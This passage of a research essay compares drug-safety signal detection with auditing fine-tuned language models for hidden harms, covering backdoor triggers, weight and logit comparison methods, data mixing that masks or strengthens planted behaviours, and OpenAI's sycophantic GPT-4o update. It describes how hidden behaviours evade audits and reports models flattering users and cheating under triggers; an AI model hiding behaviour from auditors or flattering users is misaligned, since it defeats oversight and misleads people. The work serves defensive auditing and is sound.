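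A separate search found only one relevant study. After an earlier paper had linked antiviral drugs to miscarriage, it followed patients over time and found no association between the drugs and poor birth outcomes. Nobody had confirmed any of the 56, though some may have been confirmed since the search in June 2023.

Loke and colleagues give a plausible reason why so many of these signals appear. The databases are public and online calculators produce a result within seconds, so a researcher can run hundreds of comparisons without a prior hypothesis and publish the most striking ones. Checking a signal properly takes much longer. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* also notes a significant increase in such publications.

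The FDA's own signals have a better record. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 603 potential signals that the agency published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 68.5% of them, and 78.0% of those had led to regulatory action, according to HealthDay News (2022). Regulatory action doesn't prove that a signal was right. Schneider (2022), in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*, reports that published studies supported only about a third of the actions, and that public assessments from Sentinel, the agency's own monitoring programme, supported none. The agency may have had evidence that it didn't publish. Still, the FDA has to reach a decision about its signals, whereas academics can publish theirs without following up.

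Model auditing could easily develop the same problem as the academic studies, because anyone can download two models, compare them and post a list of alarming words. But a suspicion about a model is much easier to check than one about a drug, so there is less excuse for leaving it unresolved. An auditor who suspected the retailer's chatbot of discouraging refunds could send a few thousand new prompts about refunds to both models and compare how often each one discourages them, perhaps within a day. It seems reasonable to expect anyone to run this kind of test before publishing an accusation.

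### What other fine-tunes could supply

Without the training prompts, an outside auditor can't build a matched control, but they could compare the chatbot with many other fine-tunes of the same base model. The comparison would show how much an ordinary fine-tune changes refusals, for example, or how often "refund" comes near the top of a word list. Han and Takahashi's groups of models are a small step in this direction. No published study seems to have measured false alarms on a large population of this kind, so the following procedure is only a proposal:

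1. Download 2,000 public fine-tunes of the base model and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Run the same word search, such as Diff Mining, on every model. Use the first half to calculate each word's average score and how much that score usually varies.
3. For the retailer's chatbot and each model in the second half, calculate how far every word's score is above its average, in units of the usual variation. Keep only the largest value for each model.
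4. Raise an alarm if fewer than ten of the 1,000 models in the second half have a value as large as the chatbot's.

If the chatbot is an ordinary fine-tune like the others, it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten of the 1,001 models. Searching more words doesn't change this chance, because every model goes through the same search. Testing each word separately would work less well, because about 72 of the 72,558 words would score higher in the chatbot than in all 1,000 comparison models by chance.

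The main difficulty is deciding which fine-tunes are comparable. Most public ones are probably general assistants or models for code and mathematics, so even a harmless customer-service chatbot would stand out among them. The auditor could compare the chatbot only with other customer-service models, but with 50 of those, even a value higher than all of theirs would be at the 2% level, not 1%. The training method matters too, because training an adapter changes the weights differently from full fine-tuning.

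The public models also aren't guaranteed to be harmless. If 1% are harmful, the ten highest values could all come from harmful models, and the retailer's chatbot would need an even higher value to raise an alarm. As in drug surveillance, a harm shared by most of the comparison group would also look normal.

The auditor could avoid some of these problems by training the comparison models themselves. They could write or generate harmless customer-service conversations in many different styles and tune 99 models on them. This would cost about $12,000 at the price Egler and colleagues paid. If the retailer's chatbot were harmless and comparable to these models, it would have only a 1% chance of scoring higher than all 99. But invented conversations are usually tidier than real ones, so the chatbot might stand out just because its training data came from real customers.

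## Can a large intended change hide a small harmful one?

An audit can also miss a real harm because a much larger effect raises the baseline the auditor compares it against. Drug-safety researchers call this masking and have measured it in several databases of side-effect reports. In a fine-tuned model, the larger effect is usually the change the tuner wanted.

### How one product hides another's side effect

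In the earlier example, 20 of drug X's 1,000 reports named event Y, compared with 1,000 of the 200,000 reports for other drugs. Suppose a new product brings in 10,000 reports, 9,000 of them for Y:

| | Drug X's reports that name Y | All other reports that name Y | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% | 1,000 / 200,000 = 0.5% | 4.0 |
| After | 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% | 10,000 / 210,000 = 4.8% | 0.42 |

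Drug X causes Y as often as before, but a ratio of 0.42 makes it look protective. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) falls from 4.06 to 0.41, and the information component from 2.0 to −1.2. Bayesian shrinkage doesn't help, because it pulls the estimate towards the expected count, which has risen from 5 to 47.

A much smaller product could hide the signal. Under the usual confidence-interval rule for the ROR, about 1,800 reports with the same mix, less than 1% of the database, would be enough. Signals for rare events are even easier to mask. If the other drugs had only 100 reports of Y in total, 300 more would quadruple the background share and cancel a ratio of 4.

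A product with many reports can also raise other products' ratios. If the new product had 200,000 reports and none of them named Y, the background share would halve and drug X's PRR would double to 8.0.

The obvious remedy is to delete the new product's reports and recalculate. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) developed a ratio that measures how strongly each product masks an event, so analysts know which one to remove (*A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality*). They warn that reports naming both products need careful handling. If half of drug X's 20 reports of Y also named the new product, deleting them would leave 10 out of 990, and the PRR would recover only to 2.0.

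### How common is masking?

*Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) also measured masking, using almost 50,000 drug-event pairs in EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, and the drug company Pfizer's own database. Another product masked the pair at least slightly in about 60% of cases in EudraVigilance and 84% in Pfizer's database. Important masking affected only 0.003% of pairs, mainly those involving events with few reports.

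Yet removing the strongest masking products from EudraVigilance revealed 974 new signals, some of them true. If the 0.003% refers to the same pairs, it amounts to only one or two, so nearly all of the 974 must have been mildly masked pairs already close to the threshold. The removal hardly changed how the methods ranked the pairs, so someone who reads down a ranked list loses less to masking than someone who looks only at what passes a fixed threshold.

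Covid-19 vaccines provided a natural test of whether many reports about one product can hide signals about others. They brought a huge number of reports into EudraVigilance, the European database of suspected drug side effects, in a short time. Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023), in *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, recalculated 52 signals without the vaccine reports. The lower confidence limit of the reporting odds ratio (ROR) rose in 15 cases, and in five of these it crossed the threshold of 1. For example, it rose from 0.98 to 3.47 for heavy menstrual bleeding with the blood-disorder drug caplacizumab, and from 0.81 to 2.01 for inflammation around the heart with the cancer drug azacitidine.

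Removing the vaccine reports weakened 35 of the 52 signals, though, and one pair dropped below the threshold. This is the doubling effect from the example above, since a large number of reports about other events makes an event look rarer in the background. The 52 signals had either been brought before the EU's safety committee or come from EudraVigilance, so they may under-represent signals that the vaccine reports hid completely.

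Dodd, Păcurariu and colleagues found the same split in children's reports (*Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, 2018). Removing vaccine reports raised the ratios for true side effects that are also common after vaccination, and lowered them for events that rarely follow it, especially in infants. They recommend analysing each age group separately and removing vaccine reports only when people typically report the event after vaccination at that age.

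### When 0.8 is a high ratio

Masking can be severe for one event even if it is mild across a whole database. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million FDA reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone that has lost its blood supply. They were interested in cases outside the jaw. Three groups of drugs dominated the reports: drugs that slow bone loss, HIV drugs that had attracted lawsuits, and steroids.

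To see what the ratio looks like for a harmless drug, they chose 34 negative controls with no plausible link to osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and statins. Without masking or other bias, these should have had ratios scattered around 1. Every one was below 1. Qi and colleagues then removed the dominant drugs in two stages:

| Reports removed | Median ROR of the controls | Controls below 1 |
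|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 34 of 34 |
| Bone drugs and HIV drugs | 0.38 | 32 of 34 |
| Bone drugs, HIV drugs and steroids | 0.44 | 30 of 34 |

The first stage removed less than 2% of the database, but those reports contained 58% of the osteonecrosis cases.

The controls also provide a better yardstick than 1. Qi and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the natural logarithms of the 34 original ratios and got a mean of −1.70 and a standard deviation of 0.62. A typical harmless drug therefore has a ratio of exp(−1.70) ≈ 0.18, and about 95% of harmless drugs should fall between 0.05 and 0.62. If a new drug has a ratio of 0.8, its distance from the typical control is

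z = (ln 0.8 + 1.70) / 0.62 = (−0.22 + 1.70) / 0.62 ≈ 2.4

standard deviations. Fewer than 1% of harmless drugs would score that high. The usual threshold would dismiss 0.8 as no signal at all, although it is more than four times the typical value for a harmless drug.

This calculation treats 0.8 as exact. If it came from only six cases, its standard error on the log scale would be about 0.4, which would reduce z to 2.0. Masking also may not explain the whole shift, since the median was still only 0.44 after the removals. Qi and colleagues attribute the rest to the remaining signals, but people who take antihistamines may also have healthier bones than the average person in the database. They decline to use the shift to correct any individual drug's ratio, which seems wise.

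Removing the dominant drugs raised the ratios of the drugs that had passed the study's earlier checks by a nearly constant factor, about 2.35, so their order didn't change. But it also turned 43 other drug names into signals at the first stage, most of them drugs for patients whose illness or other treatment could explain the bone damage, such as people with leukaemia or transplants. Two existing signals disappeared because their cases came from reports that also named one of the removed drugs.

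### The fine-tune's own purpose

In these examples, reports about one drug hide the side effects of another. In a fine-tuned model, the harm and the change that hides it usually come from the same training, so event competition is a closer parallel. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* uses this term for the possibility that doctors treating patients on two cancer drugs focus on serious infections and leave other reactions out of their reports.

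Reports of a drug's most common reaction can also lower the PRR for its other reactions. If drug X received another 9,000 reports, all of nausea, its PRR for event Y would drop from 4.0 to 0.4. An auditor who sorted the retailer's chatbot's changed answers by kind would have the same problem if the chatbot's new politeness had altered 9,000 of them. The auditor can easily avoid this by dividing the 20 bad refund answers by the number of prompts instead of the number of changed answers.

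Large intended changes are a bigger problem for methods that read the weights or logits, because most of these methods rank the changes and keep only the largest. WeightWatch keeps 20 directions for each matrix, Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four, and rank truncation may keep just one. Diff Mining keeps 100 tokens in each context. Suppose the retailer's fine-tuning raised the logits of 300 customer-service words by 1.0 in every context, and the logit of "nonrefundable" by 0.8. "Nonrefundable" would never be among the 100 largest increases, so its score would be zero even though its logit rose in every context.

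Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a model that its developers had openly trained to love mathematics. Nearly all of the top 100 tokens were mathematical words in various languages, and a token had to be among the largest increases in about 16% of contexts to make the list. The clues "chocolate" and "Kotlin" from the model with 52 hidden biases scored too low to have made this list. Even in that model, eight of the top 21 tokens were spellings of "AI".

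A hidden behaviour can even hide its own trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that their search for triggers worked when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. When it did, the search ranked words from the behaviour itself, such as "whale" and "hate", ahead of the trigger.

Tests on models with a single planted behaviour can't show how serious this problem is. Kassem and colleagues report that in most of their test models, only the highest-ranked feature caused the behaviour, and the other candidates had no systematic effect. This ranking helps an auditor when the planted behaviour is the main thing the model learned, but in the retailer's chatbot, the highest-ranked feature would probably be something like "polite reply to a customer".

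Because probabilities must add up to 1, a large intended increase in some words can mask a harmful change in others. Suppose that after some opening, fine-tuning raises the total probability of customer-service words from 10% to 55%. The total for all other words falls from 90% to 45%, so the probability of a word that the training didn't affect halves. A harmful word that falls from 1.0% to 0.8% looks suppressed, although training raised it relative to the other words outside customer service. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it ranks words against one another within each context. An auditor who only counts words in the answers lacks that protection, but could use negative controls, as Qi and colleagues did. The controls would be a few dozen words that neither customer service nor any plausible harm should affect. Nobody seems to have tried this on a language model.

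### Diluting the training data

The closest thing to a direct test of masking in models is to mix unrelated text into the training data and see when the comparison methods fail. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports this experiment on three small models that learned false facts from 40,000 documents. The researchers added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to these documents, then applied the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

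Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, as many as the documents, the AI agent's average grade was no higher than 2 on any of the models, and a 2 requires only naming the topic. With 80,000, the steered answers were about as unrelated to the false facts as ordinary answers. The models still learned the false facts, although somewhat less well. The small Llama model lost its trace soonest, but its belief in the false facts also weakened, so part of the apparent masking there was due to a smaller change.

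Diff Mining outperformed ADL on false baking facts at every mixing ratio that Kocher and colleagues tried. This fits the idea that a small signal can still be detectable in the logits when noise hides it in an average of activations. Mixing in web text also added pornographic words to Diff Mining's list for many of the models, possibly because earlier training had suppressed such words and the web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake these words for signs of a planted harm.

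Even at the strongest dilution, a third of the training examples were about the false facts. If 2% of the retailer's conversations mislead customers about refunds, the harmful share is much smaller than in any of these experiments. The rest of the retailer's data would probably also hide a small harm better than random web text does, because thousands of customer-service conversations all shift the model in the same direction, while random text doesn't shift it in any particular direction.

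In another experiment from the ADL study, the researchers compared the false-fact models with the raw models from before any chat training, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. So a large change doesn't always hide a small one, at least when the small one is narrow and comes last. One bad batch might leave a clear trace if a contractor tuned the retailer's chatbot on it after the main training, but might not if it was shuffled in with the rest of the data.

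#### When dilution makes the harm stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless data can make the harm stronger. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

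More training steps don't explain this effect, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long still produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest (58.7%) when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking model, and it vanished when all or none of them did.

They explain it with a simple regression. Let a be how strongly the model links German to the number task, and b how strongly it links German to the name. The lists for Michael contain both cues, so they fix only the sum:

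a + b = 1 (lists for Michael)

a = 0 (lists for other users)

With only the first equation, the model can put most of the weight on the task, so a test question that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with numbers produces no German. The second equation forces b to be 1, which makes the name a trigger.

The effect also appeared with data other than odd number lists. After training on 600 examples of obsolete bird names, again paired with the name Michael, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. In a more worrying version, the harmful examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a particular system prompt. Mixing in honest examples raised misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, but left them unchanged under a normal prompt. The added data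 had to resemble the harmful examples, and unrelated conversations weakened the effect.

The retailer's data could have this structure by accident. Suppose the misleading refund conversations all concern clearance items and come from one call centre, while thousands of honest ones concern full-price items. The honest conversations would dominate any average, and they could teach the model to mislead only clearance customers. It isn't clear whether comparing weights or logits would reveal this behaviour. Training that strengthens a trigger may also change the weights more noticeably, but no study seems to have tested this.

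### What might unmask a harm?

#### Removing the dominant part

Drug researchers have tested this remedy on real data, with the mixed results above. Similarly, a model auditor could subtract the strongest direction from ΔW, or the average difference from the activations, and examine what is left. This is the reverse of rank truncation, and in the four-weight example it would leave only the 0.04 and −0.03.

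For models, this remedy is mostly a proposal. The ADL study removed the average difference to test whether the trace was a form of overfitting, but didn't search the remainder for other changes. Two other papers give the remedy some indirect support. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, the unwanted patterns lay mostly in the weaker directions. The trigger search in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* worked only after subtracting a pattern that harmless fine-tunes shared.

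Removing the main direction of change also removes the part of the harmful direction that overlaps with it. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.8, only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the harmful direction's length remains. The remainder also points in a different direction from the original harmful one, so the words that a lens produces from it may not describe the harm. In a model fine-tuned for customer service, a tendency to mislead customers about refunds probably overlaps a lot with the main change. An unrelated political bias should survive the subtraction much better.

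#### Separating topics

The topic separation by Kocher and colleagues recovered both baking and code comments, but both were deliberate subjects of the fine-tuning, so the test doesn't show whether the method can find a small harmful change alongside a large intended one. Baking, the larger subject, also showed up in other topics, with "Cake" among the top ten tokens of at least four of the five.

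The factorisation also favours large topics over small ones, because it minimises squared error, which depends most on how well large values are fitted. Suppose a harmful topic appears in 2% of contexts, with logit increases half as large as those of a main topic that appears in every context. If both have the same number of tokens, the harmful topic contributes 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5% as much to the sum of squares. The method may use an extra topic to divide customer service into greetings and apologies before it uses one for refunds. Adding topics takes little compute, but each one gives the auditor another list of words to interpret.

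#### Testing by subject or language

This remedy has the best evidence. In the model with 52 biases, the multilingual text that brought up colour words also weakened the dominant theme. The score of "AI" fell from 60.6% to 16.7%, and "color" ranked first at 16.8%, although it was not among the 52 tokens that Kocher and colleagues list for web text.

A large intended change can also hide a harmful change in behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

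Scoring one subject at a time can raise a word's score greatly because text on other subjects no longer lowers it. Suppose "nonrefundable" is among the largest increases in every context about refunds, and refunds make up 2% of the text. Its score is 100% on refund conversations alone but 2% overall, well below the 7.7% that the word "for" reached in the model with 52 biases.

The auditor has to choose the subjects, and a harm confined to a subject they leave out will stay hidden. Drug researchers also divide their databases into groups. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* compares drugs within a therapeutic area, and *A stratification method based on clustering* proposes letting an algorithm form the groups in China's database. An auditor could likewise use a program to cluster customers' questions and run Diff Mining on each cluster, which would reduce the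 need to guess. Combining the two methods is only a proposal, and smaller groups carry risks. The study of therapeutic areas notes that earlier attempts to change the comparison group sometimes missed more true signals. Fifty clusters would also produce 50 word lists, with more chances of a false alarm.

#### Comparing with a fine-tune for the same purpose

If the auditor had a harmless customer-service model built on the same base, they could compare the retailer's chatbot with that instead of the base model. The shared purpose would largely cancel out. Suppose the intended change has length 10 and the harmful one has length 1, at right angles to it. What the auditor sees then depends on how well the comparison model reproduces the intended change:

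| Compared with | Intended change left over | Harm's share of the squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 1% |
| Rough match | 3 | 10% |
| Close match | 0.5 | 80% |

Even a rough match helps a lot, but the harmful change becomes the largest part of the difference only if what remains of the intended change is shorter than 1. Getting that close may be hard without the retailer's conversations, and two training runs on similar data also differ by chance.

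Petrowitsch and colleagues used their matched controls only to check for false alarms. They didn't subtract a control from its backdoored counterpart, so this use remains a proposal. Their published models and training data would make it fairly easy to try.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a different comparison, between five models with hidden habits and their matched controls. The habits, such as laziness or leaving out risks, appeared only in narrow situations. After further training on 450 blatant examples of its habit, which changed only a fraction of the weights, each model adopted the habit more broadly and faster than its control did. This test could confirm a suspicion that the chatbot misleads customers about refunds, since a model that has partly learned the habit should learn the rest sooner. But the auditor has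 to suspect the habit before they can write the examples.

Drug researchers can make the same kind of comparison without building anything, because several drugs often treat the same condition. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug, methylphenidate, made up 51.3% of the reports in the comparison group. Comparing the other ADHD drugs with methylphenidate alone strengthened their signals 4.8-fold. Some of that increase may reflect methylphenidate's own side effects, because a drug with few reports of an event makes the others look worse. An auditor would face the same ambiguity if the customer-service model used for comparison happened to be unusually generous about refunds, and could check by also comparing both models with the base model.

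## Do reports from users reveal what tests missed?

An auditor who can't access a model's weights or query it regularly can still use complaints from users. These complaints can expose changes that even a developer with full access has missed.

### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company wanted it to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Instead, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some in praise of hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

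OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update that made its model sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. Its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions.

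The rollout finished on a Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted roughly five days.

The sycophancy was an unintended change that appeared when OpenAI trained an existing model further. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Seeing the training data would have helped an auditor less than usual, because the fault lay in how OpenAI scored the model's answers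 during training, and the training prompts might have looked harmless.

Users' ratings therefore helped cause the problem, which was then harder to spot because users in the trial approved of the model. A person may like receiving a flattering answer and still object to a model that flatters everyone. An auditor should read users' written complaints as well as averaging their ratings.

OpenAI doesn't separate public complaints from its own monitoring, so the episode doesn't show that users alone would have caught the change. ChatGPT also had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025. Even if each had only one conversation a week, that would be about 43 million conversations a day. The retailer's chatbot, at 10,000 a day, would take almost 12 years to reach that number.

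Even a vague complaint can be useful, as a later case shows. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model's verbal habits, including its use of "goblin", which a researcher had suggested checking after noticing odd mentions of creatures. Use of the word had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

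The ratio of 78 resembles those that drug regulators calculate, but OpenAI could compute it from its own traffic. OpenAI then needed its training records to find the cause, and didn't make the connection until months later, after the launch of GPT-5.4. An outsider who received the same complaints would have known only that people found the model overfamiliar.

### What a customer can notice

Users can spot flattery, goblins, an unjustified refusal, a rude tone or a wrong sum in a single answer. Other harms look normal to the person affected. Someone who asks for code can see that it runs, but may not know that it has a security flaw until an attacker finds it. A customer wrongly told that the return period has expired will probably believe it.

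A slant is even harder to notice because it shows up only across many conversations. If the retailer's chatbot favours one make of washing machine, each customer sees one plausible recommendation. Only someone who compared hundreds of recommendations would see that it never recommends the other makes. Users don't report a backdoor because it has no effect until someone uses the trigger, and that person has no reason to complain.

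The table shows how this could work out for the retailer. All the rates in it are invented.

| Change in the chatbot | Conversations affected a day | Customers who notice | Those who then complain | Complaints in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss vouchers | 100 | 90% | 5% | 135 |
| Flatters customers | 500 | 50% | 1% | 75 |
| Misstates the return period | 50 | 2% | 20% | 6 |
| Favours one manufacturer | 200 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6 |
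| Obeys a secret trigger | 0 until an attack | – | – | 0 |

The false return period may cost customers the most, but it would account for fewer than one in 20 complaints. A manager who first fixed the problem with the most complaints would start with the vouchers.

### Why the number of reports misleads

Drug regulators have the same difficulty, and they have studied several other ways in which reports are misleading. The most basic is under-reporting, though it distorts a reporting ratio only when it is uneven. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that comparing two drugs fairly would require equal overall reporting rates and no difference in which events people report, and that analysts rarely know whether either condition holds.

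Publicity increases the number of reports. When a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox went on sale in France in March 2017, patients began to report side effects, and the media covered the story from July. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) counts how often the phrase "side effects" appeared in one section of a French health forum. It appeared eight times in 2016, 183 times in 2017 and 14 times in 2019. The rise probably reflects both real reactions to the new formula and the news coverage, but the counts alone can't separate the two.

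Publicity distorts a ratio when it affects reports of one kind of event more than others. If news coverage tripled the 20 reports of event Y for drug X in the earlier example, and nothing else changed, the PRR would rise from 4.0 to 11.5. Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market because of muscle damage, reports of the same damage rose for other drugs of its type. Cutroneo and colleagues add that recent studies have found publicity less important for signal detection than people once thought.

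New drugs may attract extra reports, peaking in the first 18 months after approval, although this doesn't hold for every drug. A fine-tuned model may be available for less than 18 months, so all the reports about it could come from the period when people are most inclined to send them.

Duplicates are easier to count. Qi and colleagues removed 4.1 million of the 24.8 million rows in the FDA data for their osteonecrosis study, about one in six. They removed only rows that shared a case number, many of which were probably updates of earlier reports. But a case gets several numbers if a doctor, a patient and a manufacturer each report it. The researchers also matched records for the same drug by treatment date, event date, sex and country, and found that another 10% of the records in one part of the analysis were probably duplicates.

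#### Reports gathered for lawsuits

Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, is an extreme example of distortion in the same study. It has been the subject of mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney damage. Its reporting odds ratio for osteonecrosis outside the jaw was 157.9, but fell to 6.33 when Qi and colleagues counted only reports from health professionals. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of the 7,027 cases (84.5%), and health professionals only 148.

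Across the whole study, 46 of the 47 drugs with a signal still had one after the lawyers' reports were removed. Law firms also encourage their clients to send in reports themselves, and these arrive as consumer reports or with the reporter's occupation left blank. For tenofovir, 942 cases fell into those two groups. Counting only reports from health professionals was a stricter test and left 35 of the 47 signals.

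Other countries' data support the lower figure. The ratio was 6.24 in Canada, where lawyers had filed none of the osteonecrosis reports, and 10.5 in Japan. The Canadian figure comes from only three cases, so it could easily be as low as 2 or as high as 19, but even 19 is far below 157.9. Lawsuits appear to have inflated the ratio about 25 times over, but the drug may still have some connection with bone damage.

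### What AI incident databases contain

For AI, the nearest equivalents to drug reports are public incident databases, compiled mostly from news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news coverage, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could have led to harm).

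An incident has to pass six filters before it appears in one of these databases. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, 1.6% would appear in the database. If only a tenth of subtle incidents passed each of the first two filters, and half still passed each of the other four, 0.06% of subtle incidents would appear.

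Researchers who work with incident data describe the same gaps. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, and almost all of those come from English-language reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event that anyone can report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that under-reporting is growing, since individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine.

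#### Counting the same event many times

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users sought support. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles over four days, so it can count a later lawsuit or follow-up story as a new incident.

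They also estimated the true numbers from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | roughly halved |

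The last row suggests that each conversation became safer, while the total number of harmful responses still grew. Someone who read only the first row would conclude that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. The estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, and they are probably too high because OpenAI measured its failure rates on deliberately difficult conversations. But the contrast between the first row and the others is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

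#### A comparison with compulsory reports

The best measurement of this bias concerns self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the California reports had as many as 22 collisions.

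Under-reporting would matter less if the two series rose and fell together, but the correlation between them was only 0.123. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as rapid growth or a stable level of harm. The two sources agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, when 9.7% would be expected by chance.

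Part of the mismatch may arise because the database included some incidents outside California and others involving Teslas under human supervision, which the researchers don't consider autonomous. The result is still discouraging, because crashes are visible, often make the news and leave physical evidence. A fine-tuned chatbot that politely misleads people should be much harder to track this way.

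Abraham and colleagues borrowed corrections for delay, publicity and exposure from infectious disease monitoring. They concluded the corrections weren't enough without experts who knew where and how companies were using the technology. Reporting ratios are used in drug safety, but no published study seems to have calculated them for AI incidents.

### What the law requires

Compulsory reports could fill some of the gaps, but few models fall under the current rules. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The deadline ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The report must name the model, describe the chain of events, and eventually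 include the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. These reports would be very useful to an auditor, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them.

A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in sensitive areas like employment. It was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). This probably delays the incident reports too. Most likely, neither duty would apply to the retailer's chatbot, because it is not a leading general-purpose model or an obvious high-risk system.

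California's law applies only to developers of frontier models and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. Members of the public can also submit reports through a state website. But nobody outside government can obtain the reports through a records request, according to CalMatters (2025), and the summary that the state will publish from 2027 won't name the models. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI incident reporting as of May 2026.

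The EU's voluntary code of practice may indirectly help bring to light problems that tests missed. Companies that sign it agree to monitor the media and incident databases, and to give users and the businesses that build on their models a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). If a retailer fine-tuned one of these models, its customers could alert the maker of the base model, although the maker might know nothing about the fine-tune.

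### Could anyone calculate a ratio for a fine-tune?

The number of users cancels out of a reporting ratio, but each report has to identify the product. The information that outsiders need is mostly missing:

| Source | Exact model version | Base model | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | Only if the news story gives it | Only if the news story gives it | Rarely known |
| EU reports on systemic-risk models | Must name the model | Not a listed item | Not a listed item |
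| California's public summary | Withheld | Withheld | Not promised |

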